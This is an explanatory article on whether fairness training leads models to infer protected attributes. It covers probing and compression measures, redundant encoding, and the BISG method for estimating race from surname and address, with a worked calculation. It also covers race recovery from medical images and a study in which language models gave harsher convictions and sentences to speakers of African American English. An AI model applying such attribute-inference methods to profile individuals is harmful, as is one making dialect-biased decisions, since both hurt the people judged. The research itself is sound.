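# Does training an AI to treat groups fairly teach it to infer group membership?

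## Fairness training, and what it means for a model to know a group

Fairness training is any change to a machine-learning model's training data, objective or weights that aims to reduce differences in how the model treats groups of people. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, gender or age for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Developers apply fairness training to models that sort job applications, score borrowers or label photographs. Language-model researchers often call it debiasing. Many of the resulting models are group-blind, meaning they do not receive the protected attribute as an input when they make decisions, even if their developers used it during training.

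A group-blind model can reach equal outcomes for men and women either by ignoring whatever differs between them or by working out from the remaining inputs who is probably a woman and adjusting her score. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found signs of such adjustment in image classifiers. The more strongly training pushed a network towards equal outcomes, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from its internal state. Experiments with other models and methods have sometimes found the reverse. This matters in practice because a model's ability to tell groups apart could be used for purposes other than fairness, such as profiling people who never disclosed their race or gender. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "knowing" a group and how one measures it.

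### Where fairness training acts

Take a company that receives 200 job applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and uses a model to choose whom to interview. The model picks 60 men and 40 women. Demographic parity is the requirement that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate. With h for the decision (1 means an interview) and S for the group (0 for men, 1 for women), it reads:

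P(h = 1 | S = 0) = P(h = 1 | S = 1)

Here the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.4, so the model misses parity by 20 percentage points. Picking 50 men and 50 women would satisfy the rule, and so would picking 10 of each, because the rule restricts only the rates, not which individuals get interviews. Equal error rate rules compare mistakes instead, for instance by requiring that qualified men and qualified women be wrongly rejected at the same rate. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, a model that picks exactly those 100 people makes no errors in either group but still violates demographic parity.

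Developers can intervene in the data, the training objective or the finished model's decisions. Massaging, which Lohaus and colleagues tested among other methods, changes the data. An ordinary classifier first ranks the past applicants. The developer then relabels some high-scoring rejected women as accepted and some low-scoring accepted men as rejected, and trains the real model on the altered labels. If the company's past record also showed 60 men and 40 women accepted, ten changes in each direction would make the numbers equal.

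During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures its errors. A regularizer adds a penalty to the loss. Lohaus and colleagues used a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by a strength parameter, λ. With average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.04λ. A larger λ brings the averages closer together but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Computing the penalty requires a group label for every training example, but the finished model never receives one.

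Post-processing keeps the trained model's scores but changes the decisions based on them, for example by lowering the cutoff for women and raising it for men until the rates match. This requires knowing or estimating each person's group when making the decision. It can also be illegal. Lohaus and colleagues point to a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, that bars different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests. Methods that produce a group-blind model look safer by comparison, so it matters what happens inside such a model.

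### Probes and compression

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an internal representation, from the previous list. In a typical classifier, the last step is to multiply each number in the final list by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a cutoff.

To find out whether a representation distinguishes women from men, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on people whose gender is recorded, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the lists of numbers the network produces. Lohaus and colleagues used a linear probe, which only weights the numbers and adds them up, on the last layer. This suits their purpose because the network's own final step is the same kind of calculation. If the probe can predict gender from the last layer, the final step could have used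 that information too.

Accuracy can be a very misleading way to score a probe, because a probe with enough data and parameters can do well on nearly any task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) and, as a control, to predict a tag randomly assigned to each word. On the model's lowest layer, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% for parts of speech and 96.3% for the random tags. The representation contains nothing about the random tags, so the probe had memorized them.

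Their remedy is to measure how much effort the probe needs. Imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both hold the representations of n individuals, while only Alice holds the group labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K equally likely labels and no learning at all, this costs n·log₂K bits, the uniform code length. The online code does better by learning along the way. Alice sends a first block of labels at the uniform price, both parties train the same probe on that block, and the probe's predictions then make the next block cheaper to send: a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. Compression, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, define it, is

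compression = uniform code length / online code length

A value of 1 means that the probe saved nothing, and higher values mean that the group is easier to read.

Suppose Alice is sending the gender labels of 16 people. With two possible labels, the uniform code takes 16 bits. In the online code, Alice sends the first four labels for 4 bits. A probe trained on those four people gives the correct label of each of the next four a probability of 0.71, so each label takes about half a bit, or 2 bits in total. After retraining on eight people, the probe gives the correct labels of the last eight a probability of 0.84, so each takes about a quarter of a bit, for another 2 bits. The online total is 8 bits, and the compression is 16/8 = 2. Suppose that another network holds gender in a more tangled form. After four people its probe still does no better than chance, so the next four labels take the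 full 4 bits, but after eight people it too reaches 0.84. The total is 10 bits, and the compression is 1.6. The second probe ends up as good as the first but needs more examples to get there.

On real data, online code length distinguishes parts of speech from random tags more clearly than accuracy does. For the next layer of ELMo, Voita and Titov report fairly similar accuracies of 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but code lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits.

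Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, invert the compression ratio, printing it as online code length divided by uniform code length. By that formula, the two networks above would score 0.5 and 0.625, and the network from which gender is easier to read would get the lower score. Yet they interpret higher compression as more gender information throughout, which fits only the ratio as Mendelson and Belinkov give it.

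### Four different claims

"The model knows the applicant's gender" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

- Someone could infer the group from the input. This is a fact about the application form and the population, and it holds or fails whatever model the company buys.
- A probe can read the group from the internal representation.
- The model uses the group in its decisions, so that a change in the group signal inside the network would change who gets an interview.
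- The model reveals the group, either through its outputs or because somebody asks it to guess. Working out a person's undisclosed protected attribute in this way, or from the model's internal state, is called attribute inference.

Group awareness falls between reading and use. It is the degree to which a representation distinguishes groups in a form the model can use.

Most overstatement comes from assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can read from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for looking inside networks, cautions that a probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use the property at all. To test for use, researchers overwrite part of the representation with numbers from another input and check whether the answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025)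 reports such tests on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, overwriting the parts of the representation that correspond to objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from those parts with high accuracy, but overwriting them no longer affected the answer.

The same gap appears with demographic groups. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, prompted the language model Mistral-7B to answer survey questions as members of groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and compared the results with real answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. A probe on one small component of the network came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own answers did. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their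 error, so the model made almost no use of the identity it was given. Simulating a survey differs from deciding about an applicant, and training a model to equalize outcomes creates pressure to use group membership that was absent here. Still, the result shows that a good probe score doesn't prove unequal treatment.

### Why "teach" cannot mean "add information"

There is a mathematical limit on what fairness training could possibly teach. Let X be the input, S the group and R the representation that the network computes from X. The mutual information I(S; X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about S, in bits, that an ideal observer gets from seeing X. The data processing inequality states that

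I(S; R) ≤ I(S; X)

A network can preserve or lose the information its input contains about group membership, but it cannot create more. If nothing in an application is statistically related to gender, training cannot make the network's representation of that application related to gender.

The ideal observer in this definition has unlimited computing power and already knows every regularity in the population, such as which first names go with which gender. Real models start with neither. A network that learns from its training data which names women tend to have gets closer to the ideal observer, but under this definition the name on the form contains the same information about gender as before.

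In some language models, fairness training can neither add group information to the complete set of hidden states nor remove it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that if no two sentences ever receive the same representations, the representations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. They considered this premise a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for transformers, the design behind current language models, both before and after training. In billions of tests on six models, they also found no two inputs with the same representation, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the hidden states. The proof holds under some conditions, all of which GPT-2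 meets, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. It doesn't cover image classifiers, where a short final layer may well discard much of what was in the picture.

If the amount of information cannot grow, what can change is how hard it is to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by replacing the ideal observer with a limited one. They fix a class V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, and define usable information as the improvement that the best member of V gains from seeing the input:

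I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X)

where H_V is the smallest average prediction cost that any member of V can achieve, without the input in the first term and with it in the second. Usable information can rise through computation. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything that the plain text does, but to a reader with limited computing power it is noise, and decryption makes it usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) draws the same line: a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the data processing inequality still stands.

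A toy case shows how a network does this without cryptography. Suppose that applications contain two yes-or-no features, that all four combinations are equally common, and that women are exactly the applicants who have one feature but not both. Neither feature alone helps predict gender, and a linear probe on the raw input can get at most three of the four combinations right. If a layer computes a number that is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they agree, a linear probe on that layer is always right. The layer makes information that was already in the application available to a simple calculation.

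Whether fairness training teaches a model to infer group membership thus depends on whether it makes the group easier to read from the representation, or easier for the model to use. Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for always choosing the most powerful probe available, conceded that ease of extraction was the more interesting target but wrote that it was hard to define precisely. Compression is one workable attempt to define it, and is consistent with the limit above, since Voita and Titov show that mutual information caps the savings any code can achieve.

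### Easier than what?

Whether group membership has become easier to infer depends on the point of comparison, and three are in use. Comparing the network with the raw input, such as an application form, shows whether the network has made the group more accessible. Comparing it with the pretrained model, the general-purpose network before anyone adapted it to a task, shows the combined effect of everything the developer did. Only a comparison with the same model trained without the fairness step isolates the effect of fairness training.

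Mendelson and Belinkov's figures show how much the choice matters. They studied language models' tendency to judge that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words, a shortcut that has nothing to do with people. They measured how easily a probe could detect complete word overlap from the representations of the language model BERT, before and after several kinds of debiasing against the shortcut, using two standard collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI.

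| Compression of word overlap (Mendelson and Belinkov) | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Trained on the task, no debiasing | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the task with debiasing, by method | 3.6–4.9 | 4.1–5.8 |

Compression is higher in every debiased model than in pretrained BERT, by a factor of roughly two or more, but ordinary training on the task accounts for a large part of that rise. The proper control is therefore the model trained without debiasing. Compared with that model, compression is higher with every debiasing method on MNLI, but slightly lower with two of the methods on SNLI. The row with random weights shows how much a probe can extract from a network that has learned nothing.

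The raw input is the baseline that researchers most often leave out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from the full input. The score of interest is then the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

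Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the kind of data they received. The probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered about the same share of the available information, 78% before the change and 82% after, so the lower score reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation. Garg also reexamined four well-known probing studies of language models, including one that claimed models represent their users' demographics. Some of the four claims held up when compared with a floor computed from the text alone, but the text itself largely explained others.

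### What a probe score cannot show

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, September 2026), which presents a theory of probe failure, illustrates how much a probe's score depends on the text. The score is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On matched sentence pairs that differed only in a gender word, a linear probe on the language model GPT-2 Small reached an AUC of 1.0. On a mixture closer to realistic text, in which three in ten sentences contained a gender word, the same kind of probe on the same layer scored 0.70.

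Most of the drop occurs because many sentences in the mixture contain no gender word. When one male-labeled and one female-labeled sentence are drawn at random, both contain a gender word in 9% of draws, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 42%, only one does, and the probe still ranks them correctly because the neutral sentence falls in the middle of the scale. In the remaining 49%, neither does, and the probe ranks them correctly only half the time. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, however cleanly the model separates the genders. The measured score is slightly lower because the probe had only 300 sentences. Hai and Li prove that this limit also applies to nonlinear probes, and in their tests on six models the more elaborate probes mostly did worse than the linear one.

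The perfect score on matched pairs leaves no room for improvement, so the test could not detect fairness training that doubled the distance between the groups inside a network. Hai and Li's estimates of that distance ran from about 8 to about 40, while the AUC stayed at 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. A score near 0.5, meanwhile, may only reflect a small sample. With 300 sentences, an audit needs gender words in roughly 5% or 6% of them to distinguish any signal from chance. Below that level, the audit is underpowered and does not show that the model is unbiased. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore most useful when the text and sample size stay the same and the scores are neither perfect nor close to chance.

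The evidence for the theory is narrow. The experiments compare two groups at a time, in English, using mostly templated sentences, and paraphrasing those sentences roughly halved the measured distances. The experiments also don't address whether anyone is harmed. In one experiment, Hai and Li applied a probe trained only on sentences with gender words to 160 sentences that mention a profession but not gender. The probe separated stereotypically male professions from stereotypically female ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models. Any study of group-blind models has to account for this, because the job title acted as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute.

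## Why deleting the group label leaves the group inferable

The simplest way to build a group-blind model is to delete the protected attribute from the data and train as usual. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020), a review of fairness definitions, calls this fairness through unawareness. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, write the rule with c(x, a) for the decision about a person with permitted inputs x and protected attribute a:

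c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x

Under this rule, a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications get the same answer. The rule doesn't limit overall selection rates, so a model that picks 60 men and 40 women can satisfy it.

Unawareness has advantages. An auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs, without any statistics on outcomes. The company doesn't have to ask people for their race or religion, so it has no such records to lose or misuse. Unawareness also fits the law in several fields. US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as home mortgages (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, 2014). In the European Union, insurers have had to set premiums without regard to gender since December 2012, but the gap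 between what men and women paid eventually grew, according to press coverage cited by Ben-Porat and colleagues.

Some people also defend blindness on principle, arguing that decision-makers should ignore race now because race would make no difference in a just society. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) doubt that this conclusion follows. Where people have already been treated differently because of their race, it is not clear that ignoring race will bring about a just society, and doing so can block efforts to repair the damage.

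### Redundant encoding

Deleting the group label often fails to hide the group in practice because the other inputs reveal it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding and describe it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". The best-known case is redlining, the denial of financial services to neighborhoods because their residents are poor or people of color. A lender can do this using a map, without a race field. Their other example is online history. Deleting a gay man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook data would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predict his own. Dwork and colleagues add that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody involved knows they exist.

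Many weak clues can together reveal a person's group. A shop might record many yes-or-no habits, each of which 60% of women and 40% of men have. Guessing a customer's gender from one habit would be right 60% of the time. If the habits were unrelated to one another within each gender, going with the majority of 25 habits would be right about 85% of the time, and going with the majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time. Real habits are related, so a real shop would need more of them, but months of browsing provide plenty.

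Dwork and colleagues propose the opposite of blindness. Somebody, perhaps a regulator, defines a distance d(x, y) for how different two people are with respect to the task, and the model must then satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x gets each outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. In the simplest version, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of approval. Setting the distance between people from different groups may take human insight into what the inputs mean in each group, so whoever sets it has to be aware of the groups. They concede that justifying such a distance is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

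Redundant encoding can also help the people it puts at risk. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, built an algorithm that searches a small sample for kinds of people for whom a trained classifier makes systematic errors, then corrects those errors. The algorithm improved accuracy for groups such as Black women even when it didn't receive race or gender as inputs, because other inputs correlated with them.

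### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) shows how much two ordinary inputs can reveal. Researchers use it to study disparities in lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout where nobody recorded race, as *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* describes, and the CFPB has used it to check lenders. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, which the US Census Bureau publishes for surnames covering about 90% of the population. It then updates that share with the person's address:

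P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

Here r is the racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(g | r) is the fraction of the country's members of group r who live in area g, and the sum runs over all groups r′.

A hypothetical applicant named Smith lives in a neighborhood of 400 White and 600 Black adults. In the census list that the CFPB used, 73% of Smiths are non-Hispanic White. In this simplified example, the other 27% are Black, and the country has 200 million White and 30 million Black adults. The neighborhood is therefore home to 2 in every million of the country's White adults and 20 in every million of its Black adults.

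- White: 0.73 × 2 = 1.46
- Black: 0.27 × 20 = 5.40
- P(Black | Smith, this neighborhood) = 5.40 / (1.46 + 5.40) ≈ 0.79

The surname alone gives a 27% probability that the person is Black, and the neighborhood alone gives 60%. Together they give 79%, because each clue raises the probability above 13%, the Black share of adults in this simplified country. For a Smith in a neighborhood of 960 White and 40 Black adults, the same calculation gives 9%.

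*Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, a study of claimants in Washington State, stresses that BISG is not designed to label individuals. Its probabilities are meant to be added up over many people, and they are less reliable for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people. Still, assigning everyone to their most probable group gives a sense of how much the inputs reveal. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) did this for voters in North Carolina, where the true answers are on file. With surname and address, 15.1% of the labels were wrong. Adding first names reduced the error to 12.1%, and adding middle names reduced it to 10.0%. Errors varied widely by group, and the surname-and-address version mislabeled 7.5% of White voters, 29.1% of Black voters and 30.3% of Hispanic voters.

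Sex also matters. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested the version that also uses first names on more than 38 million voters in six southern states that record race.

| Share classified correctly (Dasanaike) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

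Much of the gap among Asian and Hispanic voters comes from marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband from another group, the method assigns her his group's probabilities. North Carolina's files also record women's earlier surnames, so Dasanaike could classify the same women under both names. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy for women whose partners belonged to their own group.

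These errors occur where BISG's main assumption fails. It multiplies the two clues as if surname and address were unrelated within each group, but people of the same race with different surnames often live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) used voter files to measure how surnames and locations are related, and cut the average error in one Florida test from 10% to 4%.

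Language models can provide another clue to a person's race. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) asked several models to classify people from their names and used the responses to update BISG's probabilities. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gave no answer about half the time, but its output still improved the predictions because whether and how it declined also varied with the person's race. The combined probabilities were overconfident because they counted the surname twice, once through BISG and once through the model's response.

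A network trained on names and addresses can learn the regularities that BISG uses, along with others that BISG leaves out, without being given the formula. It would probably make some of the same mistakes. If such a model adjusted scores by estimated group, an Asian woman with her White husband's surname could get the adjustment meant for White applicants.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several public and private collections of scans. They report AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays carried no information about race.

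None of the mundane explanations tested accounted for the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks also worked on heavily degraded images, scoring 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole.

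Those networks were trained on race labels, so the results show only that the images contain information about race. A network trained only for diagnosis is closer to a group-blind model. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same work, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, then used a linear probe to predict race from it. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for a network trained to recognize individual patients.

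Later studies mostly confirm that such a signal exists but disagree about its strength. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained without disease labels. On 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, did only slightly better than guessing on the same X-rays.

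Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found a much weaker racial signal. They trained the same type of network as *Reading Race* to diagnose disease, using the same hospital collection, and recovered race with an AUC of only 0.64, or 0.62 on images from another hospital. They used only frontal views and one image per patient, and balanced the test set by race and disease. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Sutariya and Petersen distinguished four groups, including Hispanic patients, whom *Reading Race* left out. Still, the result suggests that careful data selection removes much of the signal. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the score at the second hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.57 but made diagnosis clearly worse.

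Researchers still disagree about the source of the signal. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of it to non-biological differences, such as how staff took the images. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks analyzing heart MRI relied mainly on regions outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artifacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound but race much less well, and the race predictions seemed to come from traits that differed between racial groups in the sample. These findings don't establish whether a diagnostic model uses race. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which race could be predicted about as accurately from single-disease X-ray models as from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so training for diagnosis had apparently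 done little to make race easier to predict.

A hospital could not make an X-ray model race-blind by deleting a column, because the model can infer race from the images themselves. Banerjee and colleagues argue that if a model used race to misclassify Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

### Dialect in text

Written language can carry a racial cue even when the writer never mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether five language models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, respond to such cues. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear similar content in two dialects and judge the speakers. The models received texts in African American English or Standardized American English and had to complete statements about the person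 behind each text. In one set, the texts in the two dialects had matched meanings.

The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. In hypothetical murder cases where they had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English.

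These models are now several generations old, and no court decides cases this way. The experiment also varied dialect and measured decisions, so it doesn't show that the models inferred the writer's race before deciding. But if a company deletes race from its application forms and keeps the cover letters, the effect on applicants could be the same whether or not the model infers race.

### When the same input means different things

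Even where deleting the label really does hide the group, it can do harm. Ben-Porat and colleagues show this with a small lending example. Each applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has one permitted input, x, which is also 0 or 1. All four combinations are equally common, and applicants repay at these rates:

| Share who repay | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

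Half of each group repays, but people with x = 1 are less likely to repay in group 0 and more likely to repay in group 1. Parenthood is a real input that can point in opposite directions like this, because having children correlates with more time at work for men and less for women.

Suppose the bank gains 2 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 3/5. There are 1,200 applicants, 300 in each cell of the table. If the bank sees each applicant's group, it lends to the two cells with a repayment rate of 2/3. Of these 600 borrowers, 400 repay and 200 default, for a profit of 400 × 2 − 200 × 3 = 200. Half of each group gets a loan.

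Without the group label, the bank sees 600 applicants with x = 0 and 600 with x = 1, and 300 in each set will repay. Lending to either set would lose 300 (300 × 2 − 300 × 3 = −300), so the bank stops lending to anyone in either group and no longer makes a profit.

In this example x is equally common in both groups and so reveals nothing about membership. Real applications also contain proxies. Suppose that the applicant's name lets the bank guess the group correctly with probability q, regardless of x and of whether the person will repay. If the bank lends only to people whose x is a good sign for their guessed group, the share who repay is

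q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

This is above 3/5 when q is above 0.8, so the bank then earns more by estimating the group than by ignoring it. Training a model only to predict repayment, without any fairness objective, would create the same incentive.

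## Why the most accurate group-blind fair rule estimates the group

Demographic parity rewards a group-blind model for estimating group membership, even when membership doesn't help predict the outcome. The most accurate rule that meets parity without the group label sets each person's cutoff according to how likely that person is to belong to each group.

### Deriving the rule

Let Y be the outcome a company wants to predict, for instance whether an applicant is qualified (Y = 1), and let η(x) be the chance that Y = 1 for a person with input x. Group 1 is the group that an unconstrained rule would accept more often, such as the men in the hiring example, and group 0 is the other group. Their shares of all applicants are p₁ and p₀.

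Accepting a person with input x is correct with probability η(x), and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − η(x). Accepting rather than rejecting them therefore raises the expected number of correct decisions by η(x) − (1 − η(x)) = 2η(x) − 1. If accuracy is all that matters, the best rule accepts everyone with η(x) above 1/2, since the gain is then positive.

Parity concerns the acceptance rates of the two groups, and Bayes' rule makes it possible to write those rates without using anyone's label. The rate for group 1 is the average, over all applicants, of h(x) · P(S=1|x)/p₁, where h(x) is 1 for people the rule accepts and 0 for everyone else. Subtracting the matching expression for group 0 shows that the gap between the rates is the average of h(x) · b(x), where

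b(x) = P(S=1|x)/p₁ − P(S=0|x)/p₀

So b(x) measures how much accepting a person with input x widens the gap. It is positive for people whose inputs are more typical of group 1 and negative for those whose inputs are more typical of group 0.

The last step puts a price on the gap. Charge the rule 2λ · b(x) for each person it accepts (the 2 only makes the result tidier), and accept a person when the gain in accuracy exceeds the charge, 2η(x) − 1 > 2λ · b(x). Dividing by 2 gives

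η(x) > 1/2 + λ · [P(S=1|x)/p₁ − P(S=0|x)/p₀]

Here λ is the weight placed on parity. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary rule, and raising λ shrinks the gap until it closes. No other rule that meets parity can then be more accurate. The rule above maximizes accuracy minus penalties, because it makes the best choice for every x. For any rule that meets parity, the gap is zero, so the penalties add up to zero and this score equals its accuracy.

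Since the two probabilities in the bracket add up to 1, the bracket equals (P(S=1|x) − p₁)/(p₁p₀). The numerator is the estimated chance that the person belongs to group 1 minus that group's share of applicants, and the denominator is a constant. The best group-blind rule therefore depends on an estimate of the attribute that the company withheld.

### Two cutoffs for the same qualifications

Suppose the groups are equally large and λ is 0.05. For a person who is 90% likely to be in group 1, the bracket is 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6, and the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.58. A person who is 10% likely to be in group 1 faces a cutoff of 0.42. Someone whose application gives no hint of their group faces the ordinary cutoff of 0.50. Two applicants who each have a 50% chance of being qualified can therefore get opposite decisions because of the group they appear to belong to.

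A larger example shows how this affects applicants. There are 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each group, and the only clue to a person's group is their first name. Half of the applicants have names typical of group 1, and 90% of them are in group 1. The other half have names typical of group 0, and 10% of them are in group 1. These percentages hold at every level of qualification.

| Chance of being qualified | Applicants with a group 1 name | Applicants with a group 0 name |
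|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 500 |

The ordinary rule accepts 600 people with group 1 names and 400 with group 0 names. That works out to 580 members of group 1 and 420 members of group 0, a gap of 16 percentage points. With cutoffs of 0.58 and 0.42, the rule instead rejects the 100 people at 0.55 and accepts the 100 people at 0.45, so it accepts 500 members of each group. Each of the 200 changed decisions adds 0.1 expected mistakes, for a total of 20.

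Ten of the 100 people who lose their place belong to group 0, the group the change was meant to help, and they lose it because of their names. Ten members of group 1 gain a place for the same reason. If the company could use the label, and if the label gave no further information about qualifications, it could reject 80 members of group 1 at 0.55 and accept 80 members of group 0 at 0.45. Each group would still get 500 acceptances, with 16 extra mistakes instead of 20, and nobody in group 0 would lose a place.

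### From conjecture to theorem

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that a group-blind model produced by fairness training has to infer from its other inputs who probably belongs to which group, because it doesn't receive the label. They proved this for the extreme case in which the inputs determine the group exactly. A flexible enough model can then compute the group and reproduce any rule that uses the label. They also proved that the most accurate way to reach parity is to use the label openly, with one cutoff per group, and that a group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates is never more accurate.

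For inputs that reveal the group only in part, Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a cutoff of the same form that year. Their objective counts errors and gives credit to decisions from which the group is hard to predict. The best rule accepts when

η(x) > c + λ · (P(S=1|x) − c̄)

where c is the ordinary cutoff and c̄ is a constant that the developer chooses. With c = 1/2 and c̄ = p₁, this is the rule derived above with λ on a different scale. Menon and Williamson turned the formula into a recipe: train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the protected attribute, then combine the two. A developer who follows it builds a group classifier on purpose.

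Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved the result for exact parity and any number of groups, under a technical condition that rules out ties. In their words, the optimal classifier "tries to guess the value of the sensitive attribute" to set the cutoff, which still averages 1/2 over the whole population. They add that the group-blind rule needs group probabilities, because the best rule that uses the group label generally fails to meet parity when a developer replaces the label with the most likely group.

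Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, credit the conjecture to Lipton and colleagues and the proof for yes-or-no decisions to Gaucher and colleagues. They study predictions of a number, such as a salary, where parity requires the predicted salaries to have the same distribution in both groups. For two groups, they show that the best group-blind prediction depends only on the expected salary given x and a quantity proportional to the bracket in the rule above. Two candidates with the same expected salary can therefore get different predictions because one of them looks more like a member of group 1. There is no explicit formula for the best salary prediction. Divol and Gaucher also show that, in some populations, the best group-blind hiring rules would reject a candidate under a lenient standard but accept the same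 candidate under a stricter one.

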